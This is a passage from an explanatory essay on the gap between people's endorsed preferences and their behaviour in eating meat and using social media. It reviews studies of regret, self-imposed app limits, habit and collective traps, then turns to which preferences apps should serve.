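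The 46% figure may be too high. Laffan and colleagues counted any answer above "not at all", so it includes people who felt only a twinge. They also acknowledge that the questionnaire may have made people feel guilty, and that some may have reported guilt because it seemed the right thing to feel. And because they asked about regret only after meals with meat, they could not compare it with how often people regret meals without meat.

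Reported regret can also understate the gap. If Martin had persuaded himself that one burger makes no difference, he might report no regret the next day, even though he would reject that excuse if he thought about it for an afternoon. This is a particular problem for studies of meat, because much of the thinking that the meat paradox describes serves to remove the discomfort researchers are trying to measure.

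Regret depends on people's standards as well as on what they do. Reducers who cited animal welfare wanted meat less often than other reducers and felt more regret about eating it, but the study found no difference in how often they ate it. If Martin and a colleague who is cutting down for health reasons eat the same number of burgers, Martin will probably report more regret. A company that used regret to compare its customers would conclude that it was serving Martin worse, although its menu and their orders were identical.

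The study also shows where reducers struggle. In cafés and restaurants, they were more likely to want, eat and regret meat than at home. At the homes of friends and relatives, they were more likely to want and eat it but not more likely to regret it, perhaps because their intentions didn't extend to those meals. The type of meal and the company were the strongest predictors. At dinner, the odds of wanting meat, eating it and eating it with regret were each at least ten times as high as at breakfast. When other people at the table were eating meat, the odds that a reducer ate it were 14.1 times as high, and the odds of eating it with regret were 7.5 times as high. For a reducer with a 10% chance of eating meat when nobody else does, this would mean a chance of about 61% when others do.

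These are correlations, and a shared dish may explain some of them. If Martin's mother makes a beef stew, everyone at the table eats beef, even if nobody's example influenced Martin. Reducers were also more likely to regret eating meat when someone else had chosen the food. A researcher can infer from that regret that the meal did not suit the person, but not that the person chose badly.

Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, used a similar method for phones. They followed 17 Android users in the United States for a week. A research app sampled participants' phone sessions, asked why they had opened each app, and took a screenshot every five seconds. Each evening, participants reviewed the screenshots and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they regretted each session.

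The participants rated 3,946 sessions. They were most likely to regret sessions they had started without a specific goal, followed by those they had meant to spend browsing social media. They regretted sessions least when they had wanted to get something done.

For Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok and Reddit, the researchers also used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort 34,313 screenshots from 664 sessions into categories such as messaging, searching and viewing recommended posts. In a test, about 80% of its labels matched the ones two human coders had agreed on. Participants most regretted sessions spent mainly on recommended content or comments. They felt somewhat less regret about viewing posts from accounts they followed, and the least about messaging and searching. They also regretted longer sessions more.

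The previous section's model, in which the harm comes from failing to stop, predicts the effect of session length on regret. But recommended content and comments still predicted regret after the researchers controlled for session length and people's reasons for opening the app. Ruth may therefore regret what she watched as well as how long she watched.

The most surprising result concerns people who did something other than what they had intended. When participants opened an app to communicate, only 37% of the screenshots showed them doing so. Yet drifting away hardly increased their regret:

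| What participants meant to do | What they did | Sessions | Average regret (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicate | Only communicated | 46 | 2.87 |
| Communicate | Did other things as well | 90 | 3.02 |
| Browse social media | Any activity | 181 | 3.95 |

People who opened an app to browse mostly did so, yet they regretted those sessions more than the ones in which they had drifted from their original intention. People can carry out intentions they don't endorse, so the gap between intentions and behaviour differs from the gap between behaviour and endorsed preferences. If Ruth opened her app meaning to scroll for an hour, and did, that would count as a success in a study comparing intentions with behaviour, even if she didn't endorse doing so.

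Guo and colleagues analysed 664 social media sessions from 17 participants, an average of about 39 each, and allowed for some people reporting more regret than others. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that these people regretted some kinds of session more than others. It can't show how common such regret is among phone users, because the sample was small and not typical of them. Twelve participants were women, 15 had at least a four-year degree, and the researchers recruited partly through university mailing lists. Participants could also delete sessions before anyone saw them, and may have deleted the ones that embarrassed them.

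The study also can't show that recommendations cause regret. Participants said in interviews that they often turned to social media to avoid other tasks. Someone who scrolls through recommended clips to put off a tax return may feel bad afterwards, but might have felt just as bad after an hour of solitaire.

The scales in the two studies make it impossible to tell whether people regret eating meat more than scrolling. Laffan and colleagues counted every answer above the lowest as regret. In Guo and colleagues' phone study, the median score for sessions in which people only communicated was 3, on the "disagree" side of the scale. Counting every score above 1 as regret would have classed at least half of those sessions as regretted, including many about which people had denied feeling regret.

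### Choosing in advance

People report regret after the event, when they may be tired, full or looking for an excuse. Researchers can instead ask people to choose in advance, then let them choose again when the temptation is immediate. If the options are the same but the choices differ in a consistent direction, people's preferences depend on how soon they will get what they choose.

In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack for the following week from a selection that included fruit, crisps and chocolate bars. A week later they brought the snacks and let everyone choose again. Among workers who had recently eaten on both occasions, 26% chose an unhealthy snack in advance, but about 70% did so when the snacks were in front of them.

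The advance choices also depended on how hungry people were when they made them. Some workers knew that their snack would arrive late in the afternoon, when they would be hungry. Among them, 78% of those who chose while hungry picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 56% of those who had just eaten. People's state when they choose evidently still affects what they choose for a week later. If an app asked Martin on Sunday to order his lunches for the week, he might order more burgers before breakfast than after it.

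Read, George Loewenstein and Shobana Kalyanaraman ran a similar experiment with films in *Mixing Virtue and Vice* (1999). Participants chose from a list that included "highbrow" films, such as *Schindler's List*, and "lowbrow" ones, such as light comedies. About two-thirds of the films they chose for the same evening were lowbrow, compared with about a third of those they chose for a later week.

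In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (2009), Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman looked for the same pattern in four months of records from an online DVD rental service, whose customers ordered films and later posted them back. Customers kept films they felt they should watch, such as documentaries, for longer than films they simply wanted to watch, such as action films. Overall, when a customer rented one film before another, they returned the two in the opposite order about 12% of the time. The probability was about 1.3 percentage points higher when the first film was more of a "should" film than the second.

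That increase is much smaller than the differences in the experiments, although it measures something else. The 12% is also a reason not to treat every change of plan as a loss of self-control. People change their plans for all sorts of reasons, and counting every change would greatly overestimate the problem, so researchers need to look at the direction of the changes. Suppose Martin's office orders 100 lunches a day ahead, and everyone can change their order at noon. If 15 people switch from a vegetarian dish to meat and 5 switch the other way, only the net 10 switches to meat suggest that meat becomes more tempting as lunch approaches.

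Even a consistent shift doesn't show which choice people endorse. Deciding on Monday to watch *Schindler's List* on Thursday takes no effort, and by Thursday a person may be exhausted and have a good reason to prefer a comedy. People can therefore choose in advance based on who they would like to be, then choose differently in the moment because of information they didn't have earlier. A more demanding test is whether people will pay to restrict their later choices, as some have done in studies of phone use.

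None of these three studies involved meat. Fruit and chocolate differ mainly in how they affect the person eating them, whereas Martin's main objection to the burger concerns the animal. Concern for others may not fade in the same way as lunch approaches, so the snack results may not apply to him.

### Records of what people bought and watched

Apart from the DVD records, the three instruments described so far rely on what people report or choose while researchers are watching. Sales figures and phone logs do not depend on anyone's memory or wish to make a good impression.

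US meat sales reached a record $112 billion in 2025 and rose by 2% in weight, according to FMI's *Power of Meat analysis marks 21st anniversary at Annual Meat Conference* (2026). More than 98% of households bought meat. These figures don't prove that the 22% of shoppers who said they were trying to cut back were failing or lying. If those shoppers had previously bought average amounts and all cut their purchases by a quarter, the other 78% would have had to buy nearly 10% more for the total weight sold to rise by 2%. That would be a large increase, but 45% of shoppers said they were trying to make more meals with meat or poultry.

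German purchase records have the same limitation. dpa-AFX's *Verbraucher hinterfragen zunehmend Fleischkonsum* (2026) reports that 93% of households bought meat or poultry between January and July 2026, two percentage points fewer than in 2022, while the quantity rose by 3%. If the number of households stayed the same, the average meat-buying household bought about 5% more. Over a quarter of meat eaters planned to eat less, but we can't tell from the totals whether their households were among those buying more. The records also leave out meals in restaurants, which were among the places where the British reducers were most likely to eat meat and regret it.

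Some apparent contradictions between surveys and sales disappear when the survey question is read closely. In AP-NORC's *Taste, cost, and health concerns far outweigh environmental considerations*, 43% of Americans who ate meat at least once a week said they ate less of it than they used to. A sixty-year-old could truthfully say this in a year of record meat sales, because the comparison has no fixed date and he may be thinking of his student days.

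Survey answers of this kind also leave out the size of the change. In an earlier survey by the UK's Food Standards Agency, 25% of respondents said they had eaten less meat, poultry or fish in the previous 12 months. The food diaries that Vonderschmidt and colleagues analysed show average meat consumption falling by less than 2% a year. The two are compatible. If the 22% of people who reported eating less meat in the Eating Better survey cut back by a fifth over a year, and the 10% who reported eating more increased by a fifth, the average would fall by only 2.4%. Diaries are self-reports too, but people can remember yesterday's dinner more easily than they can compare this year's eating with last year's.

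For phones, researchers can compare each person's reported use with their logged use. Douglas Parry, Brittany Davidson and colleagues combined many such comparisons in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media Use* (2021). The correlation between reported and logged time was about 0.38, so differences in reported use account for only about 14% (0.38 squared) of the variation in logged use. Logs are therefore a better way than self-reports to find out which of two people uses their phone more.

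An error in reported time can also create a false gap or conceal a real one. Suppose Ruth wants to limit herself to 30 minutes a day and believes that she spends 40. If her phone logs 70, her gap is four times as large as she thinks. But the log doesn't show her 30-minute limit, so she has to supply that herself.

### Which instrument to use

The choice of method depends partly on money. Surveys are cheap, and one questionnaire can reach thousands of people. Laffan and colleagues paid each participant at most £6.63 for the screening questions, a longer survey and two rounds of questions about meals. Guo and colleagues paid $200 per person and interviewed everyone three times, which helps explain why they stopped at 17 people. In experiments where people choose in advance, researchers have to supply real snacks or films and return when people receive them. A platform already has its own records,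 but outsiders usually have to buy such data or persuade users to share them.

The best measure depends on the question. A government that wants to know how many people might welcome help to eat less meat needs a representative survey, preferably one that asks about a specific intention within a set period. A video company that wants to know which clips its users regret needs ratings of individual sessions, because a general complaint about "too much time" doesn't identify any clip. Some platforms put survey questions in their feeds and use the answers in ranking. Anyone who wants to know whether a menu change reduced meat consumption needs records of what people ordered, because people who know the aim of the change may report what they think the researchers want to hear.

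A food-delivery app could easily combine several of these. It already has Martin's orders. It could ask him once what he intends to eat, and then, on a few randomly chosen days, whether he is glad he ordered what he did. It should ask about vegetarian dishes as well as burgers, so that it can compare his regret about the two.

A study could also ask participants before each meal what they intend to eat, which would show exactly when they depart from their intentions. Laffan and colleagues suggest asking about specific intentions in future work, but they warn that such questions resemble the planning exercises that help people follow through. Asking them might therefore shrink the gap the study is trying to measure.

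One sign of a bad measurement is that the group a percentage describes changes as others repeat it. The Harris Poll's 62% referred to meat eaters, but Green Queen's headline, *62% of Americans Willing to Reduce Meat Consumption*, applies it to the whole population. The error is minor here because 96% of the sample ate meat, so the corrected figure would be about 59%. The same error would be serious if the percentage described a small group, such as people who already intend to cut down.

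Another sign is that a belief is reported as a fact. In the EIT Food survey, 48% of people believed that they ate sustainably. In its press release, EIT Food (2026) states that 48% were "actually eating a sustainable diet" and presents this as evidence of an intention-behaviour gap. The survey did not measure whether anyone's diet was sustainable, so it cannot show how far people's diets fall short of their intentions.

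A figure that changes implausibly fast also deserves suspicion. Eating Better's survey originally reported that the share of people who gave health as a reason to eat less meat had fallen from 35% in 2024 to 19% in 2025. Support for such a reason rarely falls by almost half in a year. In March 2026 Eating Better withdrew the comparison because the two figures came from different groups of respondents. The key messages at the end of the corrected version still include the claim that health "fell sharply as a motivator".

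## Testing whether the gap is weakness of will

Suppose a careful study finds that Martin eats meat five times a week and would endorse eating it once. He may be giving in to temptation, there may be nothing else worth eating near his office, or he may have told the researchers what he thought they wanted to hear. To help him, the designers of a delivery app would need to know which explanation is right, because hiding the burgers won't help if he has no decent alternative, and adding a curry will do little if he already ignores one.

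The table lists seven possible causes. More than one can be at work in the same person.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | Test | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak self-control | People want to restrict their own later choices | Offer a limit they can set in advance, and see whether they use it or pay for it | Limits, or choosing earlier |
| Habit | Doing something now makes people want it more later | Pay them to stop for a few weeks, and watch what happens when the payments end | A temporary break |
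| Lack of options or control | Behaviour changes as soon as a good alternative appears | Add the alternative at the same price and effort | A better menu |
| Saying what sounds good | The stated wish fades when nobody is listening or when acting on it costs something | Hide the purpose of the study, or attach a cost | Better measurement, since there may be no gap |
| Ambivalence | Judgements waver even when nothing tempts people, and they have regrets either way | Ask several times at calm moments, and after both choices | Time and information |
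| Excuses | Beliefs that count against the behaviour weaken just before it | Measure the beliefs at a neutral moment and again just before | Deciding before the excuse arises |
| A collective problem | People won't change alone but want everyone to change together | Compare the price of stopping alone with the price of everyone stopping | Joint agreements or rules |

### Missing options, polite answers and mixed feelings

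On Davidson's definition, people show weakness of will only if they believe a better alternative is open to them. A driver who eats a sausage roll because the petrol station sells nothing else does not meet that condition, and neither does a guest whose host has already served the stew. Adding a meat-free option distinguishes these cases from weak self-control. If Martin orders the meat-free curry from the first day it appears on the menu, he had been eating meat there only because the menu lacked such an option.

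Researchers can also ask people how much control they have. In *Meating Conflict*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2022) asked 555 German meat eaters in a food-diary study to rate the statement "I can control whether and how much meat I eat." They wanted to know whether people who felt torn about meat ate less of it. They needed the control question because people might instead feel torn as a result of trying to cut down and finding it difficult.

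The same study shows one way to deal with answers that merely sound good. For six days, participants ticked the ingredients of each meal on a list of 13 categories, including potatoes and fruit, and answered unrelated questions, such as what they had been doing. Meat was only one of the categories, so they had little reason to suspect that the researchers were interested in it. Whether people will pay for help in eating or scrolling less is a stronger test, because someone who only wants to appear thoughtful has little reason to spend the money.

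Ambivalence is harder to separate from weakness of will, because in both cases the person feels torn. They differ in whether the person has reached an overall judgement. Martin has judged that he ought to have the curry. A colleague who loves beef, worries about cattle and has never decided which matters more has no judgement to act against, so whatever she orders, she isn't showing weakness of will.

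Pauer and colleagues measured ambivalence in two ways. For "felt" ambivalence, they asked people how far they experienced conflicting thoughts or feelings about eating meat, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). For "potential" ambivalence, they asked separately how positive (P) and how negative (N) people's thoughts and feelings about meat were, also from 1 to 5, and combined the answers:

potential ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

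The colleague who answers 4 to both questions scores 4. An enthusiast who answers 5 and 1 scores −1, the lowest possible score. The formula gives high scores only to people whose feelings are both strong and evenly matched. People can score highly but still rarely feel the conflict, for example because they seldom think about meat and animals together.

Two-thirds of the participants (66.8%) felt at least some conflict, although that counts every answer above "not at all", and the average was only 2.39. People who felt more ambivalent tended to eat less meat. In two further experiments, asking people to reflect on their mixed feelings made them uncomfortable, which motivated them to eat less meat. Ambivalence can therefore push people towards a decision that they might then fail to carry out.

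Neither score shows whether a person has made up their mind. A better test would be to ask them for an overall judgement on several quiet evenings. If the colleague favours less meat on Monday, thinks her diet is fine on Wednesday, and regrets the curry about as often as the burger, she hasn't decided whether to eat less meat, and an app that steered her towards lentils would be making that decision for her.

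### Limits on one's own phone

The most thorough test of self-control in media use is in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). In 2020 the three economists recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, but not TikTok. Because it counted browsers, its social media category includes a good deal of ordinary browsing.

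The researchers assigned two treatments randomly and independently. In one, participants received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. In the other, participants could set a daily time limit for each app. Phone Dashboard closed the app when the time ran out, and any change to a limit took effect only the next day. Unlike the tools built into iPhones and Android phones, it did not let most of these participants override a limit immediately.

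Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 78% of participants who could set them chose limits tight enough to restrict their use and kept them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, average use among everyone who could set limits fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limit-setting tool for another three weeks.

This is evidence of a self-control problem because a limit can only remove options. If Ruth thinks twenty minutes of clips is enough and expects to stop there, a limit would gain her nothing, and it would get in her way on the odd evening when she had a good reason to watch for longer. She has a reason to want a limit only if she expects to keep watching past the point where she now thinks she should stop. In a second test of the same kind, participants chose between a fixed sum and the payment for cutting down, and 24%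 said they valued the payment more highly because they wanted to give themselves an incentive.

People might also set limits out of curiosity or to please the researchers. Allcott and colleagues doubt this explains much, because participants kept their limits for weeks and the effect shrank only slightly. Participants who had more demand for limits and incentives also tended to score higher on survey measures of phone addiction.

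Akrasia in Davidson's sense depends on what people judge while they are acting, so a limit still doesn't prove it. Ruth's limit shows what she thinks the day before. In the twenty-first minute she may still think she should stop, she may have persuaded herself that tonight is different, or she may not be thinking about it at all.

The experiment varied how easily participants could extend a limit, which could help separate these cases. Some could extend it at once, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some could not extend it at all. A later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), explains that if temptation passes quickly, even a short delay brings people's choices closer to what they really prefer. If Ruth loses interest after two minutes, she was probably acting on impulse. If she waits 20 minutes and still wants to continue, she may have changed her mind, perhaps for a good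 reason.

The test also misses people who don't realise they have a problem, since they see no need for a limit. Participants without either treatment used the apps about six minutes a day (only 4%) more than they had predicted, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. Most people in this sample therefore seem to have known roughly how much they would use the apps.

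### How habit adds to the problem

The payments tested for habit. While the payments lasted, people who received them used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than people who did not, a reduction of 39%. If only the money had been holding them back, their use should have returned to normal when it stopped. Instead they used the apps for 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that, about a fifth of the original effect.

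A habit alone does not create a gap between behaviour and endorsed preferences. Someone who plays the piano every evening may want to play more because she played yesterday, and be glad of it. Habit becomes a problem when self-control is weak, because watching too much one evening makes it harder to resist doing so the next. The lasting effect could also have an innocent explanation, such as people discovering in those three weeks that they liked reading novels.

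Participants knew about this but hardly acted on it. They forecast fairly accurately how much they would use the apps after the payments ended. They also learned about the payments three weeks in advance, so they could have cut down early to make the paid weeks easier. They did so by only about 12% of the amount that the researchers' model predicts for people who take their habits fully into account.

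Allcott and colleagues used the model to estimate how much less people would use the apps in the long run if they had no self-control problems. Assuming that the limits had removed those problems completely, they estimated a reduction of 22 minutes a day before accounting for habit. Using the apps less today also makes people want them less tomorrow. Including this effect raises the estimated reduction to 48 minutes a day, or 31% of all use.

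The 22 minutes is a measurement, but the 31% also depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how quickly habits fade. Most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave larger figures, as did adjusting the sample to resemble the American population. However, the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and an app that simply offered limits would probably have had a smaller effect.

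Individuals also differ widely from the average. According to the 2026 brief, self-control problems account for less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A platform that cut everyone's time by 31% would take away viewing that some people endorse and leave others with much more than they want.

### What a similar test for meat would need

The two studies of meat reducers do not measure how much of people's meat consumption comes from weak self-control, so they offer no equivalent of the 31% for phones. Laffan and colleagues recorded regret, which shows that people disapprove of some of their meals but not that they would have paid to prevent them. Participants in Frie and colleagues' programme planned one action a day, but a plan to eat a vegetarian dinner does not stop anyone from eating meat instead.

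A delivery app could run the missing test fairly cheaply by letting a random half of its customers block meat dishes on days they choose. Changes to the block would take effect the next day, and the app could ask some of these customers what they would pay to keep the feature. If many reducers used the block, kept it for months and ordered less meat than reducers who weren't offered it, weak self-control would be a likely cause of their gap.

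The results would be harder to interpret than those from phones. Phone Dashboard could record nearly everything its users did on their phones, but a blocked customer can walk to a burger bar, so the app might record a success when Martin had only bought his meat elsewhere. The researchers would need to ask about all his meals, preferably without revealing that they were interested in meat.

Habit is a plausible cause of the gap, but testing it would require a separate study that paid people to eat less meat and later stopped the payments. In *Exploring when reducers and non-reducers eat red meat*, both people who intended to cut down and people who didn't described meals with red meat as convenient and routine. But these are self-reports, and a dinner can be routine because the person likes it.

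### When the judgement gives way

Martin's excuse that one burger makes no difference to any animal fits a more general pattern. *Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people attribute less mental capacity to an animal when they are about to eat meat.

In their third study, students at an Australian university looked at a picture of a cow or a sheep and rated from 1 to 7 how much it had each of 18 mental capacities, such as pain, fear and reasoning. After about 20 minutes on an unrelated task, the 120 who were willing to eat meat each wrote an essay about how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket. Half expected to taste roast meat afterwards and half expected apple, and both foods were on the table as they wrote. When the experimenter went to fetch plates, the students rated a second animal, whose meat they had just written about.

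| What students expected to eat | First rating | Rating just before eating |
|---|---|---|
| Meat | 4.31 | 4.03 |
| Apple | 4.40 | 4.38 |

All the students had thought about where meat comes from, but only those about to eat it lowered their ratings. Students whose ratings fell further also reported slightly fewer negative feelings, as one would expect if thinking less of the animal made the meal more comfortable.

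Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, had found something similar among people who had already eaten. Participants who had eaten dried beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals, and gave a cow a lower moral status, than those who had eaten nuts.

In another of the 2012 studies, which did not involve eating, students credited an animal with less of a mind when they read that it was going to slaughter than when they read that it would go on grazing. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated this study with 959 American meat eaters and found the same effect, slightly weaker. They did not repeat the roast meat experiment, so the evidence about people who are about to eat is less secure.

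People who change their minds in this way are not akratic in the strict sense. Like Martin when he makes his excuse, they do what they judge best at the time, and any weakness is in how they reached that judgement. The philosopher Elisa Aaltola (2019) draws a related distinction in *The Meat Paradox, Omnivore's Akrasia, and Animal Ethics*. "Omnivore's akrasia" is eating animal products despite having reasoned that it is wrong, whereas the meat paradox requires only that someone feels affection for animals and eats them.

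The experiments show that a belief on which Martin's judgement depends can weaken at the moment he needs it. They don't show that many people go from being convinced they should eat less meat to excusing themselves for eating it. The fall of 0.28 on a seven-point scale is small, and the researchers didn't ask the students whether eating meat was right. The students were also ordinary meat eaters, few of whom may have resolved to eat less.

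A person can also avoid the facts instead of revising them. Aaltola cites a study in which 27–28% of people used "strategic ignorance" about meat, deliberately ignoring information that threatened their choices. A researcher could test for this by offering a short film about farming and recording who declines to watch it.

Media users make excuses too. In the phone experiment, roughly a third of participants said they often or always told themselves "just a few more minutes" before putting the phone down. That thought lets Ruth keep watching without giving up her plan to go to bed. But it is not clear that her judgement changes as the students' ratings did. To find out, researchers could ask people how much they value their sleep, first in the afternoon and again as they open a video app, and compare their answers with those of people about to do something else.

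### Wanting everyone to leave

Ruth might also keep her app because her friends are on it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation by asking more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on TikTok or Instagram.

The students first stated how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else carried on as usual. They then stated how much they would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participating students at their university, including themselves, deactivate their accounts. The researchers would act on some of these answers.

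| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when other participants have also had an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants to leave | $24 | $6 |

From the first question alone, the researchers would have concluded that TikTok was worth $55 a month to its users. But in response to the last question, about 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid to remove the app for everyone on campus, including themselves.

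Both answers can be sincere. If a world without TikTok is worth zero to the average user, and she would pay $24 to get there, she is now at −$24. Quitting while others stay would make her worse off by another $55, which puts her at −$79. Staying is therefore rational and doesn't require a lapse of self-control, but it doesn't show that TikTok's existence benefits her.

*Product market traps in social media* (2026), the researchers' summary for policymakers, reports that among users who wished the platform could be switched off for them and their network, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps, where missing out hardly matters, and students put a positive value on the existence of those apps. The TikTok results therefore don't just reflect a general dislike of technology or a desire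 to take apps away from other people.

The averages are uncertain. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who did may have been unusually keen to leave. The campus-wide plan would go ahead only if two-thirds of students signed up, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45%. The answers are also not fully consistent. While 60% of TikTok users would have paid for a campus-wide break, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. On Instagram, 46% would have paid for the break and 57% preferred a world without the platform, so the difference on TikTok may not be simply because a month's break is a smaller step than abolition.

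In *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, Donaldson (2026) takes such results to mean that people stay because leaving is worse, not because they are addicted. But the two explanations answer different questions. Fear of missing out could explain why Ruth has the app, but not why she watches strangers for an hour after opening it for a friend's clip. The payment people want for leaving also doesn't measure the harm from overuse. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, far less than people wanted for giving up a platform while others kept it. Many people want to use an app less but don't want to be the only one without it.

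Meat reducers may face a milder version of this problem. Being the only one at the table not eating the lamb can be awkward, and reducers ate meat far more often when their companions did. Someone who also underestimates how many others want to cut down will think they are less likely to change together than they are. The corresponding test would be to ask Martin how much he would need to be paid to be the only one in his office eating vegetarian lunches for a month, then how much he would need if everyone there did the same.

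### Voting for one egg and buying another

California ran something close to this experiment with eggs. In November 2018, its voters passed Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, starting in 2022. *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) matched the results from 18,837 voting precincts with sales records from nearby shops. On average, 62% voted for the ban, but only 15% of the eggs sold that year were cage-free. Economists call this 47-point difference the "vote-buy gap". Cage-free eggs cost $1.37 more per dozen.

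Vukina and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between what a purchase and a vote can achieve. Suppose a shopper named Carol would pay one cent to prevent the sale of any dozen caged eggs, whoever buys them. Switching to cage-free eggs costs her $1.37 and prevents one sale, which is worth only a cent to her. A ban that also stops 1,000 other people from buying a dozen caged eggs each costs her the same $1.37 but is worth $10.01 to her, so she should buy caged eggs and vote to ban them.

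On this account, Carol makes the better choice both times, so she is not akratic, and the remedy is a rule rather than more willpower. But the calculation depends on her caring only about the total number of caged hens. If she thinks it wrong to buy such eggs herself, whatever her neighbours do, she acts against her judgement every time she buys them.

The precinct data are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. The gap was wider where cage-free eggs cost more, as the model predicts, but a higher price would also make a weak-willed shopper give in more often.

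*An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) tested several explanations for the gap with real food and money. Participants could buy a cheaper cookie made with caged eggs, a more expensive one made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They then voted on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for their group, and chose again if the ban passed. In the basic version, about 80% of those who had picked the caged-egg cookie voted to ban it. So the gap can't be due only to vegans, who vote but don't buy eggs.

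Some buyers hadn't realised what they were buying, and clear information about the eggs reduced the gap. But Lusk's *Why don't we vote like we shop?* reports that the vote for a ban still exceeded the cage-free share of purchases by 15 to 20 percentage points. Vukina and colleagues' explanation implies that the gap should be wider in large groups, because a ban achieves more in a group of fifty than in a group of five, but it was wider in the small ones. Lusk concludes that the cause is still unknown, and that people may have different preferences as voters and as shoppers.

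Weak self-control could also contribute, because a ban removes the voter's own temptation along with everyone else's. An experiment could separate the two explanations by letting participants ban the cheaper cookie for themselves alone. Those who accepted would want protection from their own later choices. Those who declined but still voted for the general ban would care about what the whole group bought.

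### Martin and Ruth take the tests

Suppose Martin's delivery app tries these tests on him, with his permission. The curry costs the same as the burger and arrives as quickly, so he does not lack an option. On four Sunday evenings the app asks how often he wants to eat meat, and he always answers once a week. He also regrets burgers but never curries, so ambivalence is unlikely. He pays £1 a week to block beef from Monday to Friday, which he would be unlikely to do just to sound good. He pays even though his colleagues will keep eating burgers.

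During a month without the block, the app asks Martin at noon how much harm one burger does. On most days he gives a much lower answer than on Sundays and orders the burger. On those days he is making excuses, so he is weak-willed without being akratic. On two days his answer is as high as on Sundays and he orders the burger anyway, which is akrasia as Davidson defined it. The block works in both cases because he sets it before noon. A message at noon reminding him of his values would probably help less, because that is when he revises them.

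Ruth sets a daily limit of 20 minutes on her video app, and her viewing falls from an hour to about 25 minutes. When she removes the limit after two months, her viewing rises to 40 minutes and stays there for several weeks, so habit probably accounted for part of the hour. At ten in the evening she thinks she needs as much sleep as she did at four in the afternoon. She would want $40 to give up the app for a month, and nearly as much if all her friends left too, because she enjoys the clips. She is therefore not in a collective trap, and she would lose something she values if she deleted the app.

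When she turns the limit back on, she chooses the version with a two-minute wait before she can extend it. Most nights she puts the phone down before the two minutes are up. When a friend has sent her something, she waits and watches it.

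## Deciding which preferences a system should serve

When Martin's delivery app asks him on a Sunday evening, he wants meat once a week, but when it asks at noon, he wants a burger. The tests explain why his answers differ, but not which one the app's designers should act on. The designers of Ruth's app face the same problem when her twenty minutes are up and she wants another clip. Most proposals for better feeds assume that designers should act on the answer people give on reflection.

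### The case for the reflective preference

A reflective preference is one that a person still holds after thinking it over. On Sunday, Martin can weigh the harm to animals, his budget, his enjoyment of burgers and the fact that he will want one on Wednesday. On Wednesday, he usually justifies eating the burger by playing down the harm to the animal. He would reject that excuse on Sunday, which is a reason to trust his Sunday preference more.

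Martin also identifies with his Sunday answer. Brown gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire and would rather be a painter. In Brown's view, people's second-order desires make them who they really are, even when those desires don't determine what they do.

Another argument starts from the practical fact that somebody has to arrange the options. Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein imagine a cafeteria where customers take more of whatever is displayed prominently. Its director can't just give people what they would choose on their own, because what they choose depends on where she puts the food. Thaler and Sunstein want her to make customers better off by their own judgement. They take this to mean helping people choose as they would with full attention,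 complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The designers of a feed like Ruth's likewise have to choose which clip the app shows first and whether the next one starts automatically, so they need some standard for those decisions.

### Watson's question about higher-order desires

In *Free Agency* (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson asked why a second-order desire, a desire about another desire, should have any special authority. If Martin wants a burger and also wants not to want it, he has two conflicting desires, and calling one of them "second-order" doesn't show that it is more truly his own. He might even have a third-order desire to be rid of the second-order one. The series could go on for ever, so stopping at the second level looks arbitrary.

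Frankfurt replied that the series ends when a person commits to a desire wholeheartedly and sees no reason to reconsider. This seems to describe Martin on his Sundays. But people can be wholehearted about foolish things, so the reply explains why the conflict stops but doesn't fully explain why the person should act on the desire that prevails.

Watson argued that a desire's authority comes from what the person judges to be good, whether the desire is first-order or higher-order. In *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) list rival accounts of what makes an action a person's own, based on such judgements, Frankfurt's higher-order desires or Bratman's long-term plans.

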